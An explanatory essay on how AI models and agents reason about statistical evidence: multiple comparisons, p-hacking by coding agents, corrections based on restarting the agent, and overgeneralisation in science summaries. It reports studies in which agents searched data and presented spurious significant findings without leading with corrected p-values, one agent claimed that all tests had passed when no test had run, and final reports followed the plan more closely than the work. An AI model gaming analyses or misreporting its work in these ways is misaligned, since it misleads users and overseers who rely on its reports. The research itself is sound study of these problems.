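The same researchers ran two smaller experiments. For the first, they generated two datasets of 200 people with columns for consumption of a drink, health, lifestyle and awareness of health. The drink improved health in one dataset and damaged it in the other. They showed three models each dataset twice, calling the drink "HealthPlus" once and "UltraSugar" once, and asked whether it was beneficial or harmful according to the data.

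GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called the drink beneficial when it was named HealthPlus and harmful when it was named UltraSugar, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in all four cases, regardless of the name or the data. Each model was therefore right in two of the four cases, as often as someone who never looked at the data.

A product's name can be a reasonable clue. Someone who knows nothing else about a drink called UltraSugar has good reason to doubt that it is healthy, and weak data should not remove that doubt entirely. But the researchers had asked for a judgement based only on the data, and good evidence should have changed at least some of the verdicts. Four cases per model are too few to estimate how often models judge by the name instead of the data, but the experiment does show that a correct verdict about a familiar-sounding product may not depend at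 all on the figures the user supplied. Anyone can check this easily by changing the name and keeping the data, or the reverse.

### Dutch research grants

The second experiment used real data on applications for research funding in the Netherlands, taken from a 2015 study that reported lower success rates for women. The researchers asked the models whether the data showed bias in favour of men. Some models treated the difference in raw percentages as the effect of gender, and others explained it as Simpson's paradox. According to the researchers' own analysis, the data support neither conclusion.

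Simpson's paradox could explain the gap only if women applied more often in the disciplines where few applicants of either sex succeed. The researchers plotted success rates by discipline and found no such pattern. Some disciplines appeared to favour men and others women.

Some committees could still have been biased. To check, the researchers took the logarithm of each discipline's odds ratio and divided it by the standard error. If no committee favoured either sex, these values should look like random draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and they did. The result for medical sciences was significant when tested alone, but one such result among several disciplines can easily arise by chance.

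So the data do not show bias in any discipline, but they don't rule it out either, since a moderate bias in a discipline with few applicants would be hard to tell from chance. The models that answered "Simpson's paradox" attributed the overall gap between men and women to where they applied, as at Berkeley, without checking whether this was true of the Dutch applicants. That answer was as unsupported as "the committees are biased", though it probably sounded more sophisticated.

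### Newer tests

Today's leading models are much stronger at programming and mathematics than any of these ten, and would very likely score higher. Researchers have since built more demanding tests, though these cover statistical analysis more broadly. SleuthBench plants misleading patterns in tables of data and alters well-known datasets so that a model can't rely on having memorized them. That precaution would matter for the Berkeley figures, which will have appeared many times in any model's training data. In *CausalGame* (2026), the model starts without important variables and has to work out which ones to request. This is closer to the position of someone who sees only the bottom row of the drug table.

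*StatABench* (2026) combines 404 questions on 18 statistical topics with 30 open-ended tasks that require a model to analyse data from start to finish and write a report. The best systems scored 61.86 out of 100 on the open-ended tasks. Most of the differences between models came from statistical mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable method or misreading a result, so better programming alone would not eliminate them. *Fisher-R1* (2026) reports that models working as agents, which write and run their own analyses, may still make subtle errors on well-defined hypothesis tests, such as the one the Dutch data required.

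## Patterns found by searching the data

The one significant result among the Dutch disciplines is an example of a wider problem with searching data for a pattern and then using the same data as proof that the pattern is real.

Suppose the company with the new website design surveys 1,000 customers, 50 chosen at random in each of 20 regions, and asks a language model where the new design is most popular. In every region, customers are in fact evenly split. Each region's percentage has a standard error of about 7 points, so the highest of the twenty will typically be around 63% even though no region has a majority. The same 63% would be fair evidence of a majority if the company had chosen that region before seeing any answers, but here the region was chosen because its percentage was the highest.

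### Many tests and forking paths

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An analyst who tests at the 5% level calls a result significant when p is 0.05 or less, so a true null hypothesis produces a false positive 5% of the time. In 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Selective reporting, or publishing only the striking results, hides the problem from readers.

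Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a dataset on the behaviour of 100 people and asked it for interesting patterns. Claude Code tested all pairs of variables and led with the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities a month (p = 0.019). Ten variables, for example, would make 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests of true null hypotheses would give at least one p-value that low 58% of the time. Claude Code disclosed that it had searched every pair, which gave careful readers a reason to doubt the result.

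A search can mislead even if the analyst runs only one test. Suppose an analyst looks at survey results for men and women, sees that the women are further from an even split, and tests only the women, but would have tested the men if they had been further from it. If both groups are in fact evenly split, this single test gives a false positive 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, of the time, nearly twice the stated 5%. The analyst may do this without hiding anything or realizing that they searched. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this problem the garden of forking paths.

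### Two repairs

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value must be 0.0025 or less to count as significant, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. In the survey, a region would then need about 71% support instead of 64%. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects.

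Both corrections need a complete list of the tests, including those the analyst would have run on different data. A held-out sample needs no such list. The company sets half the answers aside, lets the model search the other half without limit, and then tests the one pattern it found on the untouched half. Because this is a single test chosen in advance, the 5% rate holds. The standard error is about 1.4 times as large as it would be with all the answers, since the test uses only half of them. Researchers can also preregister by committing to an analysis before they see the data, which *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes as the traditional remedy.

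### Agents asked for a finding

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when there is no effect to find. They simulated 100 trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants, half of them randomly assigned to the programme. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, each measured at six and twelve months. They asked the agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate a team's next study, and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the regression.

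Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect on 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol on 88% and GPT-6-Luna on 98%. A single test chosen in advance would do so on about 5%. Running eighteen independent tests, one for each outcome at each date, and reporting the best would give a significant result 60% of the time, which is close to Opus's rate. Luna's rate corresponds to about 76 independent tests.

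The prompt invited the agents to search the data and told them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding, so reporting a significant result is less of a fault than failing to say how the agent found it. Opus, Sonnet and Sol corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple comparisons, counting a median of 312 to 378 tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But no agent ever returned the corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the agent, the opening of the written report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, and 31% to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason to doubt the finding. Someone who read only the first paragraph would often not have learned that the search had weakened the evidence.

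A model's behaviour on one dataset is a poor guide to its behaviour on another. Gunsilius and his co-authors also gave agents a survey of fast-food restaurants from before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. They reran Luna on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. It chose each way of measuring employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not. Sonnet 5.5, which had reported a false finding in 74% of the simulated trials, showed no such tendency here. It explained in one run that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It sometimes recognised the famous study behind the data, but disguising the data made almost no difference.

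### Agents told what to find

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.5, each analysed international survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded in 2 runs that the data supported the hypothesis, and Codex did so in 3. When the prompt told them to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code reached that conclusion in 18 runs and Codex in 5.

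Claude Code's estimates changed far less than its verdicts. The share of estimates that were significant in the hypothesised direction rose from 19% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. The way it got from estimates to a verdict changed more. Under the new prompt, 12 of its 20 plans didn't say what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 runs declared support. A user who asks for favourable results is partly responsible for getting them, but someone who later reads the conclusion may never see the prompt.

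*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) also found that models' conclusions shifted with the prompt, in 4,946 runs with four models from 2025 and three datasets. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs that declared support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt openly encouraged a search for supporting analyses than when it called the hypothesis implausible. An LLM judge that read the full record of each run rejected 57% of runs under the prompt that pushed hardest for support, compared with 23% under the neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models tested, so it judged some of its own runs.

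Assigning an agent an opinion has a weaker effect, which may have disappeared. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 that they held a particular view, such as being for or against immigration, and asked for a rigorous analysis. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then picked one to report. Agents with opposite views got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they searched, and the gap widened again when they chose what to report. Gunsilius and his co-authors repeated the immigration experiment. With Sonnet 4.6, 22 of 37 agents reported a significant effect that matched their assigned view. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did, although Luna had found an effect in 98% of the empty datasets when asked for a compelling one.

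The final step in the experiment by Miao and colleagues is also evidence on whether automated systems pick their best run after the fact. Their agents could see all 100 results and tended to report one that suited their assigned view better than the average of the last round did. Systems that automate whole research projects also choose the question and design the experiments, so they have more to select from, but the experiment did not measure how often they select in this way.

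Researchers who use a language model to take measurements, for example by labeling thousands of texts, must also choose a model and a prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that when two groups of texts did not really differ, at least one of the tested combinations produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. This figure shows how often a determined researcher could find a false difference, but it does not measure how many researchers search for one.

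### Many agents, one dataset

Agents' analyses vary even when nobody pushes them toward a particular result. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models and found that their analyses differed between runs with identical settings. Agents can be compared with people on the immigration data, which 73 teams of researchers had already analysed. The table compares the estimates of Alizadeh and colleagues' agents under the neutral prompt with those of 20 of the human teams. Each team or run has equal weight in the percentages.

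| | Number of estimates | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 342 | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Claude Code | 1,058 | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| Codex | 359 | 23% | 61% | 16% |

Codex's results had a similar spread to the human ones, while Claude Code fitted about three times as many models and more often found nothing significant. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) looks at another much-studied question, whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. It reports that 76% of human analyses and 86% of agents' analyses concluded that they do.

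Such disagreement means that a confidence interval from one analysis is too narrow, because it accounts for chance in who was sampled but not in which analysis the agent chose. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration data that had passed a methodological review. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. Some of that width comes from the agents with assigned opinions, but only 71% of the estimates were negative, so a user who asks one agent once could easily be misled about how settled the answer is.

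### Sound methods and unwarranted conclusions

StatABench mainly tests whether a model can choose and apply a suitable method. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% of the benchmark's 404 closed questions correctly. On the 30 about multiple comparisons, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 70%, with a Wilson interval from 52% to 83%. Many questions come with a dataset and a kit of 35 statistical functions, and the reference answer is the output of the right function with the right settings. A model fails if, for example, it looks for outliers when it should test whether two groups have equal variance. Some failures come from mishandling the tools, and DeepSeek-V3 improved from 54% to 85% on these practical questions when it had better software to coordinate its steps.

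The open-ended tasks in *StatABench* come closer to testing whether a conclusion is warranted, because one criterion is whether the report deals with bias and reaches defensible conclusions. The better of two systems scored 77 out of 100 on this criterion. However, the score is weak evidence because agreement between the LLM judge and the human raters on this criterion was only 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement.

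An agent can choose a correct method every time and still overreach. Luna favoured whichever choices came out significant in the restaurant data, yet GPT-6.1-Sol found no major error in 98.5% of its analyses when it reviewed them with the estimates and p-values removed. Human experts also have trouble detecting this. In the study by Miao and colleagues, most reviewers passed 31 of 40 analyses from agents that had been steered towards opposite conclusions. Each analysis was defensible by itself, and the fault lay in how the agent had selected it, which a reviewer cannot see in the finished product. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes the ability to find the truth, which tests like StatABench mostly measure, from a willingness to let only the evidence shape the conclusion.

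### What agents leave out of their reports

A reader could allow for a search if the agent reported it fully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' stated plans, actions and final reports in 5,851 sessions with software developers. The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. That is partly unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report contained four claims. More worryingly, when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run.

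Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied software work and did not measure whether agents disclose discarded analyses. The agents in the employment experiment often did mention their other tests somewhere. Still, the software study is a good reason to count tests from the automatically recorded log instead of relying on the agent's summary.

### Running the analyst again

An agent's searching may be easier to correct than a human's, partly because the log shows the analyses the agent tried and dropped, and people rarely keep a complete record of theirs. An agent can also start afresh repeatedly with no memory of the data, which no human analyst can do.

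Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They draw many random subsets of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then restart the agent on some of the subsets and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Let u be the p-value the agent reported, a₁ the share of restarts that choose the analysis on subsets where it gives a p-value of u or less, and a₀ the share that choose it on the other subsets. The corrected p-value is

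u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀]

If the null hypothesis is true, a fraction u of all datasets would give a p-value this low. The formula estimates the fraction among only the datasets for which the agent would have chosen this analysis. When the agent's choice doesn't depend on the result, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value doesn't change.

In one example, Luna analysed the immigration data for a think tank that wanted a compelling finding, and reported p = 0.0123. Luna chose the same analysis again on 79 of 500 subsets where the result was at least that strong (a₁ = 0.158) and on 32 of 500 where it was weaker (a₀ = 0.064). Correcting for this difference raises the p-value to 0.030, which is still significant.

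Applying Bonferroni or Holm to the tests in the log would be simpler than restarting the agent, but the log omits the analyses the agent would have run on other data. These corrections can also lead to underclaiming. On the restaurant data, Sol counted 26 analyses and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, which would dismiss the finding. The correction based on restarts gave a p-value of 0.053. In 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, Sol's own handling of multiple comparisons kept the effect significant in 30, and the correction based on restarts kept it significant in 39.

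In the employment trials with no effect, the restarts reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5%, using 640 restarts per dataset. They also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance found the effect 79% of the time, while the corrected test found it 49% of the time. The method also works less well when a vague request leads the agent to choose a different analysis each time. In 19 of the 99 trials without an effect, no restart chose the original analysis again.

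Miao and colleagues use repeated runs to measure how unusual a result is among the analyses someone might reasonably have reported. Their m-value is twice the share of logged analyses that are at least as extreme in the same direction. Luna's immigration result had an m-value of 0.23, so it was not unusual among them. Of the estimates human researchers had reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they had chosen at random from the logged analyses. Building the collection of analyses cost about $100. However, the m-value depends on which analyses the collection contains, and it does not measure the evidence against the null hypothesis. Summaries of logs can also miss important choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the list of choices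 they had drawn up.

All the restarts use the same prompt, so they reproduce only the agent's part of the search. A user who reads the first answer, asks for another angle and stops at a result they like adds their own search. A held-out sample still works, as long as neither the user nor the agent looks at it until they have chosen one claim to test.

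## Findings stated more broadly than the study allows

Scope overreach means applying a finding to people, conditions or times that the evidence gives no good reason to include. It can spoil the report of even a well-run study. For example, if a held-out sample confirms that most customers in one region preferred a new design when the company asked them, that doesn't show that customers in another country prefer it, or that the same people still will next year.

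*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) gives an example from a diabetes trial. Young people with type 2 diabetes took either the drug dulaglutide, at one of two weekly doses, or a placebo. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled their blood sugar better than the placebo did but did not affect their body mass index. In its summary, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

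This phrase contains all three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for in models' summaries. It replaces a result about particular patients with a generic, a general statement without a quantity, so the reader can't tell how many patients the drug helps. It changes the past tense to the present, which suggests that the result holds now and not only in the trial. It also turns a description into a recommendation, because a doctor can prescribe a "treatment option". The summary omits the comparison with placebo and the 26-week duration, so a doctor who read only the summary might assume that the drug works for years or beats other drugs, neither of which the trial tested.

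### From the participants to everyone else

A trial measures an average effect over its participants, so the result depends on who they were. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in patients under 65 and by 2 points in older ones. If 80% of the trial's patients are under 65, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2, or 8.4 points. In a clinic where 20% of patients are under 65, it is 3.6 points. The general claim "this drug improves recovery" is true in both places, but the effect in the clinic is less than half what the trial result would lead it to expect.

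The trial's confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it covers only random error. If the standard error is s, and the true effect varies from place to place with a standard deviation of τ, a rough 95% range for the effect in a new place is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

If the standard error s is 2 points and the standard deviation of the effect between places τ is 3, the ordinary 95% interval around an estimate of 8.4 runs from 4.5 to 12.3, while the range for a new place runs from 1.3 to 15.5. A larger trial shrinks s but not τ, and a trial in a single place gives no estimate of τ. Extending its result to other places therefore takes outside knowledge, such as how the drug works or how similar drugs have done elsewhere. Sometimes that knowledge is good enough to justify a broad claim that the trial alone could not.

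### The 4,900 summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected the 25 most recent research abstracts from each of eight leading journals, four medical and four general science. They also took 100 full-length medical articles. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of these texts, and the newest models wrote theirs in March 2025. Two researchers then marked whether each original and each summary contained at least one broad claim (a generic statement, a present-tense result or a recommendation). A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, marked 100 of the texts again and largely agreed with the first two.

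Only 20% of the 100 original medical abstracts contained a broad claim. The table shows the percentage of their summaries that contained one, for three ways of asking for a summary.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
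| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |

In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee say that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Those figures are the table's percentages minus the 20% of originals that already made a broad claim, so DeepSeek's 46% becomes 26% and Llama's 93% becomes 73%. The six newer models rarely did the reverse, each removing a broad claim from at most 7 of the 100 abstracts.

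Peters and Chin-Yee also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. Within the Llama and Claude families, the rate rose from older to newer versions. OpenAI's models got worse up to ChatGPT-4o, but ChatGPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4 Turbo. Ten models with one reversal are weak evidence that the trend will continue.

The Claude models' summaries came closest to the original abstracts in scope. In the main analysis, none of these models differed significantly from the abstracts, and Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising science. The evidence supports this recommendation well for Claude 2, but less well for its successors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced a broad claim into 22 summaries and removed one from 2. By the paired test that Jiang and colleagues used for Linda and Bob, the difference is (22 − 2)/√24, or 4.1 standard errors. The published analysis also adjusted for the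 prompt and other settings, which made its estimate less precise. The estimated odds of a broad claim were 2.3 times those of the originals, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 5.5. This interval is too wide to show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet preserved the scope of the abstracts.

### Models against expert summarisers

Peters and Chin-Yee could compare models with people on the 100 full-length articles, which medical experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not contain broad claims significantly more often than the articles themselves. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together had 4.85 times the experts' odds of making a broad claim (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

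Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so multiplying the odds by 4.85 doesn't make something 4.85 times as common. If 30% of the experts' summaries made a broad claim, 4.85 times the odds would mean that 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the share. Peters and Chin-Yee blur this in their abstract when they call the models' summaries "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations.

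The pooled figure also averages over large differences between models. When Peters and Chin-Yee compared each model separately with the experts, the odds ratio was about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo in one of its four rounds, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest of the three, wrote 400 of the 600 summaries, which lowered the pooled figure.

Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that the experts set a high standard for comparison, since they were specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office has more reason to exaggerate. The result shows that three models were less restrained than careful human summarisers, but not how the models compare with journalists or publicists.

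### When a broader claim is harmless

Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its original text but did not assess whether the research justified the broader claim. They acknowledge this and add that generics can make science easier to understand and that readers reasonably want to know what a result means for them now.

The coders were in effect counting changes from the past tense to the present. The three kinds of broad claim were generics, present-tense claims and recommendations. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations nearly always are, so a text with any of the three will nearly always have a present-tense claim. Peters and Chin-Yee break down the changes for eight combinations of model and prompt, covering four older models. In all eight, the number of summaries counted as broader than their originals equals the number that moved from the past tense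 to the present.

Some of these changes of tense are trivial. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Few readers would act differently because of that. Another abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee present this as an example of a change of tense, but it also turns a correlation into a cause, which is far more serious.

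So the 26% to 73% range doesn't measure the share of summaries that would mislead someone. It includes harmless rewording and misses some real overreach, such as a summary that left out the dose and the 26 weeks but kept the past tense, or one that exaggerated an abstract that already contained a present-tense claim.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, thinks the study is better evidence of whether summaries are faithful to a text than of whether they distort the underlying evidence. The study counts any departure from an abstract's wording as an error, but abstracts in leading medical journals are among the most cautious writing that scientists produce. The discussion section of the same article may go much further, and readers expect a summary to do some of that interpreting.

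That seems right about what the study measured, but the broader claims are still a fault in the models' summaries. The experts who write for *NEJM Journal Watch* also summarize research to help readers make sense of it, and they did so without broadening the claims much. People who ask for a summary usually read it instead of the article, so they can't restore what the model left out. Whether an omission matters depends on the detail. Losing the past tense of "associated" hardly matters, but leaving out the 26 weeks could matter a lot to a patient who will take the drug for decades.

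A test of whether models claim only what the evidence supports would keep the finding fixed and change the study behind it. In one version, a treatment works in a trial of 9,000 patients in twelve countries. In another, it works by the same margin in 40 students at one university. A model that takes the study's scope into account should write a broader summary of the first than of the second.

### Asking for accuracy

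In this experiment, telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made broad claims more likely, with odds 1.90 times those under the plain request (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, making a broad claim in 24% of its summaries with this instruction and 31% with the plain request. Asking models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

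Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they stress that nobody has tested this. The instruction was also vague. A request for accuracy doesn't specify that the dose or the past tense should be kept, and "Type 2 diabetes patients benefit from this drug" is not obviously inaccurate without them. This vagueness could explain why the prompt didn't help, but not why it made the results worse.

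A more specific instruction seems to work better. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase scientific findings or rewrite them as news, and measured whether the results sounded more or less certain than the originals. With a simple prompt, certainty changed in 51% of paraphrases and 64% of news versions, and it rose more often than it fell. Adding three instructions, to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the level of certainty, reduced these figures to 40% and 42%. Only the instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. Even then, four in ten sentences were more or less certain than the original, so the prompt corrected the average much better than it corrected individual sentences.

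Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that instructions to match claims to the evidence helped most when the model had the full text of its sources. An agent that has seen only a two-line extract in a search result can't report a limitation that the extract left out.

Strict instructions can also make a model claim less than the evidence supports. In *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot study with 16 sets of research papers, an explicit policy for matching conclusions to the evidence made the models' conclusions systematically too cautious.

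### Temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, so its answers vary little. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend 0 when a lot depends on the summary.

Belem and colleagues found the opposite for certainty. All the models they tested altered the certainty of the text more often at a temperature of 0 than at 1, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and tasks, and scope is different from certainty. But together they make it hard to recommend a temperature of 0 as a general fix. In any case, most people use chatbots through websites that don't let them change the temperature.

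### Later models

There seems to be no direct replication with models released after March 2025. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the same kinds of generalisation did not reliably appear. The check covered only one article, and Grawitch calls it anecdotal.

The experiments by Belem and colleagues come closest, though they measured certainty rather than breadth. They tested some larger models on rewriting findings as news, the task with the most changes.

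| Model | More certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

The larger Claude models raised certainty less often than the small one. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it, so its users had more reason to worry about underclaiming than overclaiming in this task. Human-written news texts about the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 24% of cases, but the comparison is loose because those writers had their own sources and editors.

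Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain. Agreement on this among 129 human annotators was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The model was closer to the average human opinion than a typical annotator was, so the overall direction of its judgments is more trustworthy than any single one.

When Belem and colleagues tested 500 whole abstracts instead of single sentences, five models raised the certainty of a claim 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers had not checked their judge for abstracts against people to the same standard as their judge for sentences. Singha Roy and colleagues also found scope expansion to be a recurring fault when newer agents write research reports from many sources. Together these results make it likely that models from 2026 still broaden findings, but we can't tell from them how often a current model would do so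 in the simple task that Peters and Chin-Yee set.

### How people and models read a generic

A generic is misleading only if readers take it more broadly than the evidence allows. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine. Each conclusion appeared as a bare generic ("statins reduce the risk…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely the finding applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each.

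This table shows how many points higher or lower each group rated the generics than laypeople did. Laypeople here are people without a postgraduate or professional degree.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Experts in the two relevant fields were more sceptical than laypeople, while both models were less sceptical than laypeople. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, which suggests that knowing a field's weaknesses matters more than having an advanced degree.

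The models' higher ratings may be justified. Many trials support the claim that statins prevent heart attacks, so a model trained on reports of those trials has good reason to rate it highly. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge, and Peters and colleagues accept that such ratings may at times be warranted. The survey gave only the conclusion, without the study behind it, so its results can't distinguish too much trust in generics from knowledge of the literature. Fifty runs of one model are also less independent than fifty readers, which makes the smaller differences less certain than they look, though ChatGPT-5's full-point gap in credibility is harder to dismiss.

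People and models together rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely they applied, which suggests that changing the tense is not always harmless. The effect was much stronger for psychologists than for laypeople, and weaker for both models. Peters and Chin-Yee had proposed that developers make models summarise results in the past tense, but these ratings suggest that doing so would help lay readers less than one might hope.

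At the end of the survey, people and models chose the best wording for a statistically significant result with a medium-sized effect. Among people who made a choice, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% preferred the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified version in 52% of its runs. In one run, it explained that hedging "can dilute the message" for readers who aren't experts.

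DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4% of runs, although it had given generics the highest ratings for how widely they applied. A model's ratings therefore don't predict how it will write. Peters and colleagues suggest that models overuse generics in summaries because they rate them too highly, but DeepSeek's choices don't fit that explanation well. ChatGPT-5's 52% comes from a single question about an unnamed treatment, so it shows a preference in that case but doesn't show how often ChatGPT-5 would write a generic about a real study.

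*Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier models tended to treat generics as universal statements, reading "birds can fly" as "all birds can fly", a mistake that people also make.

### Scientists do it too

In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue that people generalise automatically and that scientific training only partly restrains them. They cite an experiment with invented animals called lorches. People told that 30% of lorches had some feature tended to accept the sentence "lorches have this feature". Other people, told that the sentence was true, expected over 90% of lorches to have the feature. A writer can therefore make a general claim based on 30% of cases that readers take to cover over 90%.

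Some overgeneralising is unavoidable, because no study can check its result in every group of people. Ten yes-or-no traits, such as sex or smoking, are enough to divide people into 1,024 groups. Peters, Krauss and Braganza therefore count as bias only the generalising that a scientist could have avoided with some care.

Reviews of published research have found many conclusions that are broader than the study allows. In one review of 1,149 psychology articles, 89% used at least one generic to report results, and articles with larger samples used them no more than articles with smaller ones. The psychologists therefore failed something close to the test of warrant described above. In another review, of 223 articles in a leading journal, about 94% of the studies had sampled only people in Western countries, but 76% drew general conclusions about people.

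In the later survey, psychologists and biomedical researchers distinguished "statins reduce risk" from "statins reduced risk" more sharply than laypeople did. This counts against a possible defence of scientists' generics, which is that they imply "other things being equal" and other scientists understand this. If that were so, experts should read the two sentences in nearly the same way. Experts often write overly broad sentences even though they recognise them when rating them.

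Research on AI also states findings too broadly. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%) of abstracts of papers evaluating AI systems move from a result about particular models to a claim about "AI" as a whole. Singha Roy and colleagues cite Peters and Chin-Yee's odds ratio as showing that "LLM summaries" are nearly five times as likely as human ones to overgeneralise, without mentioning that it came from three models and 100 medical articles.

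In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that models may have learned to overgeneralise from scientific papers, which are part of their training data. Another possible explanation is that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Peters points out that many of the original texts did not contain the generalisations found in the models' summaries, so the models can't simply have copied them from the texts they were summarising.

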